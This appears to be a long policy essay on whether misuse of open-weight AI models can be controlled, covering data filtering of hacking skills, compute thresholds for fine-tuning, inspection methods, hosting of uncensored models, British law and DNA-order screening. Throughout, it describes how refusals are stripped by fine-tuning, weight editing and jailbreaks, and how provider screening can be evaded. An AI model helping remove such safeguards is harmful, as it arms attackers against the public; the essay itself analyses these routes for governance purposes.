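Filtering out hazardous biology works as well as it does because the subject is fairly self-contained. In October 2026 Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, provided a test of filtering out hacking, a subject that is not self-contained.

While training its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it meant to release and kept the ordinary programming work. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

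Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test gave each model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and up to three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
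| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The cuts look more effective when described as doubling the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But an attacker can often choose among flaws, so a tool that works on four out of five is hardly less useful than one that works on nine out of ten.

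Even without the security material, further training raised the score from 33 to 81 percent. The most plausible explanation is that security work relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was deliberately training. These include reading unfamiliar code and interpreting error messages.

Filtering could probably take more than a sixth off a hacking score if it were more thorough and applied earlier. Moonshot, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, did not filter from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was probably still there. A filter may also miss a lot, since an ordinary bug report can teach a model about a flaw without looking like hacking material. A more thorough filter would have to remove bug reports, security patches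 and discussions of common programming mistakes, which would make the model worse at programming.

Kimi K3 is a possible counterexample, because it was strong in general but comparatively weak at writing attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. If the output K3 learned from contained little hacking, K3 would be a capable model with a gap in this one skill, which is what a filter tries to produce. That would show that programming ability does not immediately bring hacking ability. However, K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap on Moonshot's test after more general training, although it may still be weak at the harder browser attacks that exposed K3's weakness.

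Moonshot's aim is also relative. The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer can meet such a standard and still release a more dangerous model every year, as long as another developer has already released one that is more dangerous still. This approach has some merit, because defenders need time with new tools, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. But the standard only limits how much each release adds to the danger and sets no limit on the total.

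The rival model in the table limits the value of the cuts more directly. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is also open and scored higher than the cut model, so an attacker could recover half of the lost 9.5 points by downloading it instead, much as India could turn to another seller of nuclear fuel.

### Dangers that filtering suits

Filtering training data works best when a danger depends on exact facts that most users never need and that appear in a small, recognisable part of the data. Hazardous virology comes close to meeting these conditions. Filtering protects most when the knowledge is also hard to look up. In biology, this probably means practical knowledge of how to carry out and troubleshoot difficult experiments, more than the textbook facts that multiple-choice questions test. Nobody has yet shown how well filtering removes this practical knowledge.

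Chemical weapons may be a harder case. Much of the relevant chemistry is old and widely published, and a model that reasons well about industrial or medical chemistry could probably fill in some of what a filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that its success carries over to every kind of weapon.

The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking, and it is even less suited to preventing fraud and manipulation. A model can fake a convincing letter from someone's bank without any secret knowledge. It only needs to write well and have some understanding of people, and no developer could remove those abilities without making it useless as a language model.

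Where filtering suits the danger, a developer has to do it thoroughly, since OpenAI's partial cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss seem to have made little difference. The developer also has to decide before pretraining, when nobody knows exactly how capable the model will be. If the finished model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the developer can filter the data only for the next one.

When a subject can be filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of merely removing the model's refusals. But hacking ability still comes with the weights, protected only by whatever refusals the developer has added. Any further control has to apply to what the recipient does with the weights.

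## Whether the act of fine-tuning can be controlled

Suppliers could discourage reprocessing because power stations ran without it. Fine-tuning fails that test, the first of the five, because adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download it. If governments banned fine-tuning, people could still run open-weight models as released. But a hospital could not train one on its own clinical notes, and speakers of a language the developer had neglected could not improve the model's performance in that language.

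Smaller organisations would probably lose most. Many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models, as a European Commission spokesperson pointed out in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Instead of fine-tuning a model, such a business could put instructions and examples into every request. This works for simple tasks but makes each request longer and more expensive. Training a model from scratch would cost far more than most could afford.

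A ban would also hinder safety work. Developers usually use fine-tuning to train models to refuse requests, and to restore refusals that a customer has removed by accident. Hossain and colleagues had to fine-tune models to find out how easily the models lose their refusals. A law could exempt such work, but someone would then have to tell a researcher's training run from an attacker's, even when the two are identical.

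People can often put a model to dangerous use without fine-tuning it. Free software removes refusals by editing the weights directly, jailbreaks get past them without changing the model, and some recent open-weight models refuse very little. Fine-tuning also fails the other three tests. It needs no special facility, outsiders cannot see it happen on a private computer, and too many people already own the hardware for a few suppliers to withhold it.

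Regulators have therefore mostly left fine-tuning alone and looked for a part of it to control, usually the runs that use the most computing.

### Limits on computing

Rules about training often count operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

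Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, that took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on a million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The million tokens is an assumption, but it is probably more than removing refusals would require, since ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

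The European Union's AI Act gives duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For the largest Llama, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about five million times as many as in the million-token run. Since the number of weights stays the same, a third of the computing corresponds to a third of the training data, so in effect anyone can fine-tune this model on up to 5.2 trillion tokens without becoming a provider.

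Someone who crosses the threshold doesn't need permission, but they must document the changes and the data they used. If the original model took more than 10²⁵ operations, as this Llama did, the Commission presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave the same date in July, after amendments had postponed other parts of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

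A stricter reading is possible because the one-third figure is based on a broader test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed what a model could do. The Commission could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its risk, however little computing it takes. But the Commission treats the one-third figure as decisive in its FAQ, and the duties apply only to those who put a model on the EU market, so someone who keeps an altered copy at home would have none.

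California's legislature tried a fixed threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, spending more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. That is about four-fifths of the operations used to train the largest Llama, a model the bill would not have covered.

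For smaller changes, SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible. The developer could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a modified copy would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Its safety plan would also have had to explain how the developer tested for the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. This makes more sense than regulating millions of users, because the developer can act before release.

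The bill's drafting was less successful. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, which arguably leaves out editing the weights directly. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy also included a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That may have been a drafting error, but it would have excluded models whose safeguards had been removed for less.

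A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, sets much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Any permitted run above 10²² would need approval and monitoring, but smaller runs would not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

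They also acknowledge that nobody can feasibly stop people from using already released weights, but they think governments can prevent large modifications. Under the treaty, anyone could still make smaller ones, such as fine-tuning the largest Llama on about four billion tokens, without telling the authorities.

| Rule | Limit on further training (operations) | Multiple of the million-token run | Effect above the limit | Status |
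|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A third of the original training; 1.3 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama | 5 million | Duties of a provider | Duties in force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵, if it cost over $10 million | 12 million | Duties of a developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 4,000 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| Draft treaty, ban | 10²³ | 40,000 | Prohibition | Proposal |

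Such limits can still catch an attempt to add abilities on a large scale. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing. If the attacker rents H100s, a common AI chip, at $2.50 an hour and gets 40 percent of their top speed, a million dollars buys about 6 × 10²³ operations. That would break the treaty's ban, but it would not make the attacker a provider in the EU. Scher and colleagues put the training of gpt-oss at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is nearly three times what the attacker could afford.

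Even restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the training data can take far less computation than the treaty monitors. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology to a model with 6.9 billion weights by training it on about 300 million tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the largest Llama on the same text would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

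A government could lower its limit far enough to cover safeguard removal, but the limit would then also cover nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model. A hospital that fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 50 million tokens of clinical notes would use the same 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations as the million-token run on the largest Llama.

### What inspectors could verify

Any limit also needs someone to check that people keep to it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways for states to do this. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually trust a combination of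 these, although much of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

The plan covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It leaves out smaller ones, partly because checking them could mean intruding on consumer hardware and would require more precise measurements. Two thousand H100s running for three months, again at 40 percent of top speed, perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The million-token run takes less than a millionth of that, so an operator could hide it as easily in a monitored data centre as at home.

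Nuclear inspectors have more room for error than inspectors of fine-tuning would. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so a discrepancy of a few grams in a plant's accounts is not an emergency. Unaccounted computing has no comparable threshold below which it is safe. Whistleblowers and interviews also help little, because they depend on a project having many staff, and one person can fine-tune a model.

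Recent experiments show that inspectors could at least recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current it drew. From five seconds of data, their detector identified whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, with 97 percent accuracy on models not used to develop it. It was least reliable when the operator disguised light fine-tuning, although an additional rule caught most of those cases.

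The method requires physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site, which is conceivable for a few hundred data centres but not for every office with a powerful computer. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) avoids the extra sensor by using readings the chip already produces. But the operator controls the software that reports those readings and could fake them.

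Even perfect detection of training would not reveal its purpose. An inspector would see only that the hospital and the attacker were each training a model. To tell them apart, the inspector would have to obtain the finished models and test whether they still refused harmful requests, and the attacker would have every reason to hand over a different copy.

Bookkeeping has the same weakness. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. States give the agency itemised lists of the nuclear material at each site, and Krawec's nearest equivalent is an inventory of the hardware in a data centre. She rates this as hard to achieve because no international body has the authority to demand it. Even a complete inventory would list the chips but not the copies of models stored on them. Krawec is more hopeful about a public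 database of news, research papers and company announcements, which could be compiled without anyone's consent, but it would miss an altered model that its owner kept secret.

Enforcing limits on large training runs already gives inspectors reason to monitor smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that it may be hard to exempt data centres with only hundreds of chips, because better algorithms get more out of each chip and developers can combine several sites for one run. The draft treaty goes further and requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, which fall below that threshold, and think it would be wrong to try. Yet 16 H100s, running at 40 percent of top speed, could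 finish the million-token run in a little over six minutes.

### Whether chips can take the place of plutonium

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that AI lacks the kind of ingredient that made nuclear controls possible. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them, which economists call an excludable input. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable because they are scarce and a bomb needs them for its chain reaction, though not every reactor does, since CIRUS ran on natural uranium.

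The closest thing AI has to a point of control is computing power. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Kahn and Horowitz accept that production is concentrated but doubt that it will stay that way. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced chips to China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Above all, a trained model is software, which people can copy indefinitely and companies often profit from distributing.

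Advocates of chip controls, such as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), reply in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that computing power is measurable, that nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of it, and that governments can intervene at chokepoints in the supply chain. They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, licensing their use and building limits into the hardware. They concede that any fixed limit would soon be out of date, and want regulators to be able to revise it quickly. The revisions would have to be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 240 over five years.

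For large training runs, the reply is fairly convincing. Smuggling a few hundred chips doesn't defeat a control on projects that need tens of thousands, along with the electricity to run them. The control works as long as chips are hard to collect in large numbers without being noticed, even if they are less scarce than plutonium.

The same reasoning fails for small runs because it depends on quantity. Removing refusals takes a few minutes on a few chips, and anyone who can run the model already owns or rents those chips. A cartel could prevent safeguard removal only by denying people the hardware to use released models, and then there would be little point in releasing them. Kahn and Horowitz are therefore right about fine-tuning, even if they underestimate what chip controls could do about training.

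They also underrate another excludable input, the model's weights. Nobody outside the company can fine-tune a model until the developer gives them the weights or another way to do it. This control is real but brief, because open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service for their closed models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the result over the internet without receiving the weights. The bargain drafted for President Ford in 1976 similarly included reprocessing as a service.

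Besides screening customers and their data, the provider can put the same harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one. If the original complies with 5 percent of them and the fine-tuned model with 95 percent, the model has lost its safeguards, even if the training examples looked harmless. Unlike an inspector or a court, the provider doesn't have to decide whether the customer intended this. If a company accidentally weakens the refusals of a tutor for schoolchildren, the provider can tell it that the model failed the test, and the company can try again.

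Researchers have nevertheless found ways to evade this kind of screening. Providers say they do not rely on it alone. When OpenAI opened its GPT-4o model to fine-tuning in August 2024, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' models and monitored how customers used them. Monitoring helps because the altered model stays on the provider's machines. The provider can close the account and delete the model as soon as it notices a problem, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy. But an attacker who needs only a few answers may get them before the provider notices.

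This protection has drawbacks for customers, which are among the reasons people want open weights. A hospital, for example, has to send its clinical notes to an outside company, which its patients or the law may not allow. It also depends on the provider to keep the model available, and it cannot run the model on its own machines if the connection fails or the price rises.

Screening works only where the provider controls all access to the weights, so it is hard to extend to open-weight models. Cloud companies that offer to fine-tune these models could apply the same tests, but a customer they turned away could download the model and fine-tune it elsewhere.

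### Licences as promises of peaceful use

A developer who releases a model's weights can still attach licence conditions. OpenAI chose the permissive Apache licence for gpt-oss, which allows people to modify the model for almost any purpose, while Meta's terms for Llama prohibit certain uses. Meta's terms resemble India's promise to use the CIRUS reactor peacefully. The recipient agrees not to do harm with the product, but the supplier may have no control over the step that makes harm possible. If a licence prohibits only harmful uses, removing the model's refusals does not by itself break it.

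A developer could instead prohibit safeguard removal itself, or require permission for it, which would be the nearest equivalent of a consent right. To enforce this, the developer would have to discover that someone had altered a private copy, identify them and take them to court, possibly in another country. Companies with lawyers and reputations to protect would probably comply, but other recipients cause more concern. Prohibiting all fine-tuning would be clearer, but the European Commission excuses open-source models from some paperwork only if their licence allows modification. Models that pose a systemic risk do not qualify in any case.

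Consent rights were partly enforceable in nuclear trade because reactors need new fuel every year or two, and a supplier could stop deliveries to a buyer that broke its promise. Even then, India usually found another seller. The developer of an open-weight model has no further deliveries to stop. It can refuse to license its next model to someone who broke the terms of the last, but that person already has a working model and can download the new one from anyone who passes it on.

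## Whether the steps after fine-tuning can be controlled

A state has to repeat reprocessing for every tonne of spent fuel, but once one person has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals, everyone else can copy the result. So most people who use altered models never do the fine-tuning that a rule against safeguard removal would forbid.

### One copy is enough

If a ban on reprocessing stops 99 out of 100 attempts of about the same size, about 99 percent of the plutonium stays in the fuel. A ban on safeguard removal could deter the same share of people and achieve almost nothing. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards, and found them under 1,303 accounts. If a ban had deterred 99 percent of those account holders, any one of the remaining 13 could still have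 supplied everybody else.

If *N* people independently try to alter a model and each has a chance *q* of evading the control, the chance that no altered copy appears is (1 − *q*)^*N*. If *q* is 0.01, that chance is about 37 percent with 100 people and about two in a million with 1,303. One success also matters more than it does in the nuclear case, where a secret plant arms only the state that built it.

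A control could still gain some time, because somebody has to alter each new model separately. But an altered version of Gemma 4 was ready 90 minutes after the original, so a control could have gained little time in that case.

Copying makes the original release permanent too. A country that returned an American reactor under a 123 agreement would no longer have it, but someone who returns a model file may have kept a copy, and the developer usually doesn't know whom to ask. Hugging Face publishes the number of downloads but not who made them, and Sokhansanj notes that people who repost a model there don't always require the login that the original developer required.

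A case from November 2026 shows how little a host can undo, even when every user would want the host to succeed. A security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five containing malicious files. Most of the five were advertised as uncensored, and two hid a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the collections had been downloaded 2,428 times. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available that day on another site, Ollama, and that anyone who had already downloaded a model still had it.

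KIberblick recognised the copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Hosts could share lists of hashes to block known altered models. But any change to a file changes its hash, and people routinely compress and repackage models for ordinary reasons.

A government that cannot stop the first alteration or retrieve the copies can still try to control later steps, such as distributing altered models, running large ones, and doing the physical work that some weapons require.

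### Hosting platforms

Most users depend on a copy someone else made, so the download site is an obvious place to intervene. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 collections of altered models on Hugging Face in September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July 2026. That figure covers only three labels, while Sokhansanj's search used many more, including "roleplay", so the lower number does not show a decline.

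Altered models are a small part of the site, which held more than two million models when Sokhansanj counted. One unaltered Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the altered models together. The altered models' labels are mostly accurate. When Sokhansanj tried 50 harmful requests on 20 of these models, they complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for five unaltered models.

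Distribution does well on the first of the five tests for a controllable step, because most people can manage with the original models. Security researchers and others with a good reason to want an altered model could apply for one. Distribution also seems to have few suppliers. The five busiest accounts served 61 percent of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, and the top 20 served 86 percent. Most of these accounts appear to belong to individuals or small teams, and the largest, which held 1,593 collections, may belong to one person.

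But there are few of these suppliers because using them is convenient, whereas few countries could export reprocessing plants partly because the plants were hard to build. If Hugging Face closed the 20 accounts, other people could upload the same files, and they would not need a large site to do it. By Faisal's figures, Hugging Face's 226,310 collections in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, take up 2.56 petabytes. That is an average of about 11 gigabytes each, which is less than a cheap memory stick holds.

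Image models deleted from one site have already reappeared on another. Civitai, a site that people used mainly for pornography, changed its policy in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them. The deletion did not get rid of the models, but the return of roughly a tenth on a single site suggests that many became harder to find.

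Distribution fails the second test because a determined attacker doesn't need it. Journalists removed the refusals from a model in less than ten minutes. Blocking public copies would mainly stop people who wouldn't bother to do this themselves, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Most of the damage from fake nude images comes from large numbers of casual users, so making the tools harder to find could prevent a good deal of abuse. It would do much less to stop one skilled person who wanted help with a pathogen.

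### What the platforms prohibit

Hugging Face has rules that could apply to some altered models. Its policy bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the policy from May 2026. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reports that people must also reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual abuse material or support terrorism before they upload it. The company can remove content that ConductAtlas describes as outside the listed categories, case by case.

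Rules about purpose are difficult to apply to a model with no particular purpose. An altered model will write malicious code for anyone who asks, but it will also write a crime novel or test a company's own network. GitHub, a site for sharing software, considers a project in context, including its configuration and how its makers market it, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. This catches people who advertise a tool for abuse, but someone who uploads the same tool with a more neutral description has a better chance of keeping it online. Hugging Face seems to have the same difficulty. Stokel-Walker reports that it removed a model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up.

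A host could test the model rather than rely on its description, much as a company that sells fine-tuning can test its customers' models. Given the gap between 19 and 80 percent, a fairly short test would probably pick out most altered models. It would also pick out unaltered models that seldom refuse. Developers often publish a version that has only been through pretraining, which researchers need, and some finished models refuse very little. One of Sokhansanj's unaltered models complied with 39 percent of the harmful requests. A host would therefore have to compare each upload with the model it came from, and explain why it deleted an altered copy but hosted an official model that complied just as readily.

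Enforcement is weak even where the rules are clearer. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a central value, including consent to how people's identities are represented. Three years later, a European watchdog tested nine of the site's leading image tools and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Only 3 percent of the tools had any moderation. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but also cites reports that users have uploaded harmful ones.

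Malware is the exception. Hugging Face, which has a partner that scans models for malicious code, took down the five infected collections within days of the researcher's report. There is no legitimate reason for a model file to contain a hidden Windows program, so nobody had to weigh its good uses against its bad ones.

### The British offence

British law now has an offence aimed at one kind of model with no good uses to weigh against its harms. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so model weights clearly count. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

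The offence deals with copying better than a ban on safeguard removal would, because everyone who keeps a copy commits it, no matter who adapted the model. It also applies to British nationals and companies that act abroad. Police still have to find the copy, but they already search suspects' devices for child sexual abuse images and may find the model there. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that border officers will be able to require a person they reasonably suspect of carrying such images to unlock a device.

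People have a defence if they did not know what the model was and had no reason to suspect it, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Further defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. The factsheet also describes a power to permit the testing of models, without which a developer could hardly check whether its own model produced illegal images. A hosting company does not commit the offence if it stored the model unknowingly and removed it promptly on finding out, so it has a reason to act on reports but not to search for such models.

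The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The published text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as prospective in late August, so the new offence was not yet in force. There are therefore no prosecutions from which to judge it.

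Parliament could define the offence this narrowly for three main reasons. Older laws already defined the forbidden images, so it did not need a new test for dangerous output. Making the images is a crime whatever the maker intends to do with them, so a model adapted to produce them has almost no lawful users, and the defences can cover those few. People also build specialised models for this purpose, so a court can examine evidence such as the images used in training.

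Hardly any of this applies to a general model that has lost its refusals. The person who altered it may have wanted it for fiction, security testing or a weapon, and the weights would look the same in each case. A prosecutor might argue that an altered image model facilitates the creation of illegal images, but would find it harder to show that anyone had adapted it for that purpose. The wording would fit better if someone had trained a model specifically to help make biological weapons. A law on the British pattern could therefore cover training that adds certain dangerous abilities, but would miss most safeguard removal.

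The Act uses a similar definition for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The relevant section, *Purported intimate image generators*, covers making, adapting and supplying them, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on enforcing it. The law again depends on what the tool is for, and fake nude images of people who have not consented are easier to define than unsafe chemistry.

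### Running a large model

Everyone who uses an altered model has to run it somewhere, including people who altered it themselves and didn't need to get it from anyone else. Controls on running models could therefore reach people whom controls on distribution miss, at least when the dangerous model is too large for a home computer.

The leading open-weight models are too large to fit on one chip. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights, and its successors are probably no smaller. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the model and some working space. Buying 16 H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

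However, hardly anyone needs to buy the chips. Renting 16 costs $40 an hour, at $2.50 per chip, and storing the weights at half a byte each would roughly halve that cost. Money is a minor obstacle, so any control would have to come from the company that rents out the chips.

A cloud company can learn who its customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. Identity checks would at least leave a trail for investigators after an attack. But the reporting requirement covers only training, so a customer who only runs a downloaded model would not trigger it.

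Recognising misuse is harder. A company that rents out whole machines can see that its chips are busy and how much data goes in and out, but it normally does not read what customers send to the model. Many customers, such as hospitals, pay for that privacy. To find an altered model, the company would have to inspect the machines its customers rent, and it would then know only that the model did not refuse requests. Running a model also fails the first test completely, because peaceful users have to do it too.

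A company that runs the model itself and sells answers is better placed to control its use, since every request passes through the company's servers. These companies had mostly stayed away from altered models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that connects customers to many providers. But at the end of August 2026, a start-up called Abliteration began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released that month. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026), the company offers the model for offensive hacking and security testing, and says it will not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

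Abliteration's customers don't need the skill to alter a model or the machines to run one. But the company is a known business that could check who they are and refuse requests. It presents its service as a way for customers to set their own rules, and it promises on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, that it keeps no data by default. It could still screen requests as they arrived, but if an attack came to light a month later, there might be little data left to examine.

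According to 商傳媒, the American government introduced a voluntary framework in August under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release. The framework does not cover open models, 商傳媒 reports, and no federal policy requires developers to build safeguards into their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. A rule for companies like this one looks enforceable, since they advertise, take payments and have far more to lose than an anonymous account holder, but it would not affect customers who moved to their own machines.

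Smaller models are easier to run on personal devices. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion weights, which fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressed versions can run on a phone. Small altered models were also about as compliant as large ones, and some with 14 billion weights matched or beat versions with 70 billion.

A model can comply with a harmful request without being able to help much, and the larger Llama models contained much more knowledge of hazardous biology than the small ones. Controlling large machines would therefore keep the most capable models from people who could not get past the checks. But developers keep improving small models, so a government that relied on this control would have to accept that desktop computers could run more dangerous models each year.

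### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some weapons still require physical work after the model answers. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, sending the sequence as text and receiving the molecules by post. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

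At this step, unlike the other two, the company reads the order before it supplies anything, and can see from the order whether the customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. Nobody has to infer a purpose from how heavily a chip is being used. Most biologists never need the sequences that cause concern, and the company can ask the few who do for evidence of their work. The supplier in effect has a consent right, which it exercises one order at a time.

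Controls on biological material also help when an altered model is widely copied. The model can give the same advice to a million people, but each of them would still have to obtain the material. This protection is only partial, because living things reproduce, so a group that succeeded once would not need to order again. However, the group could not share the virus itself online, as it could a model.

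The rules on screening are much weaker than the idea behind them. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which researchers with federal money should buy only from companies that screen. It did not cover private buyers without federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with better enforcement, but they missed the deadline. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

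Much of the industry screens anyway. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to screen, has estimated that they hold about 80 percent of the world's capacity. The remaining companies matter more than their size suggests, because a customer turned away by one company can try another, and careful screening raises a company's costs above those of competitors that don't screen. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem with India.

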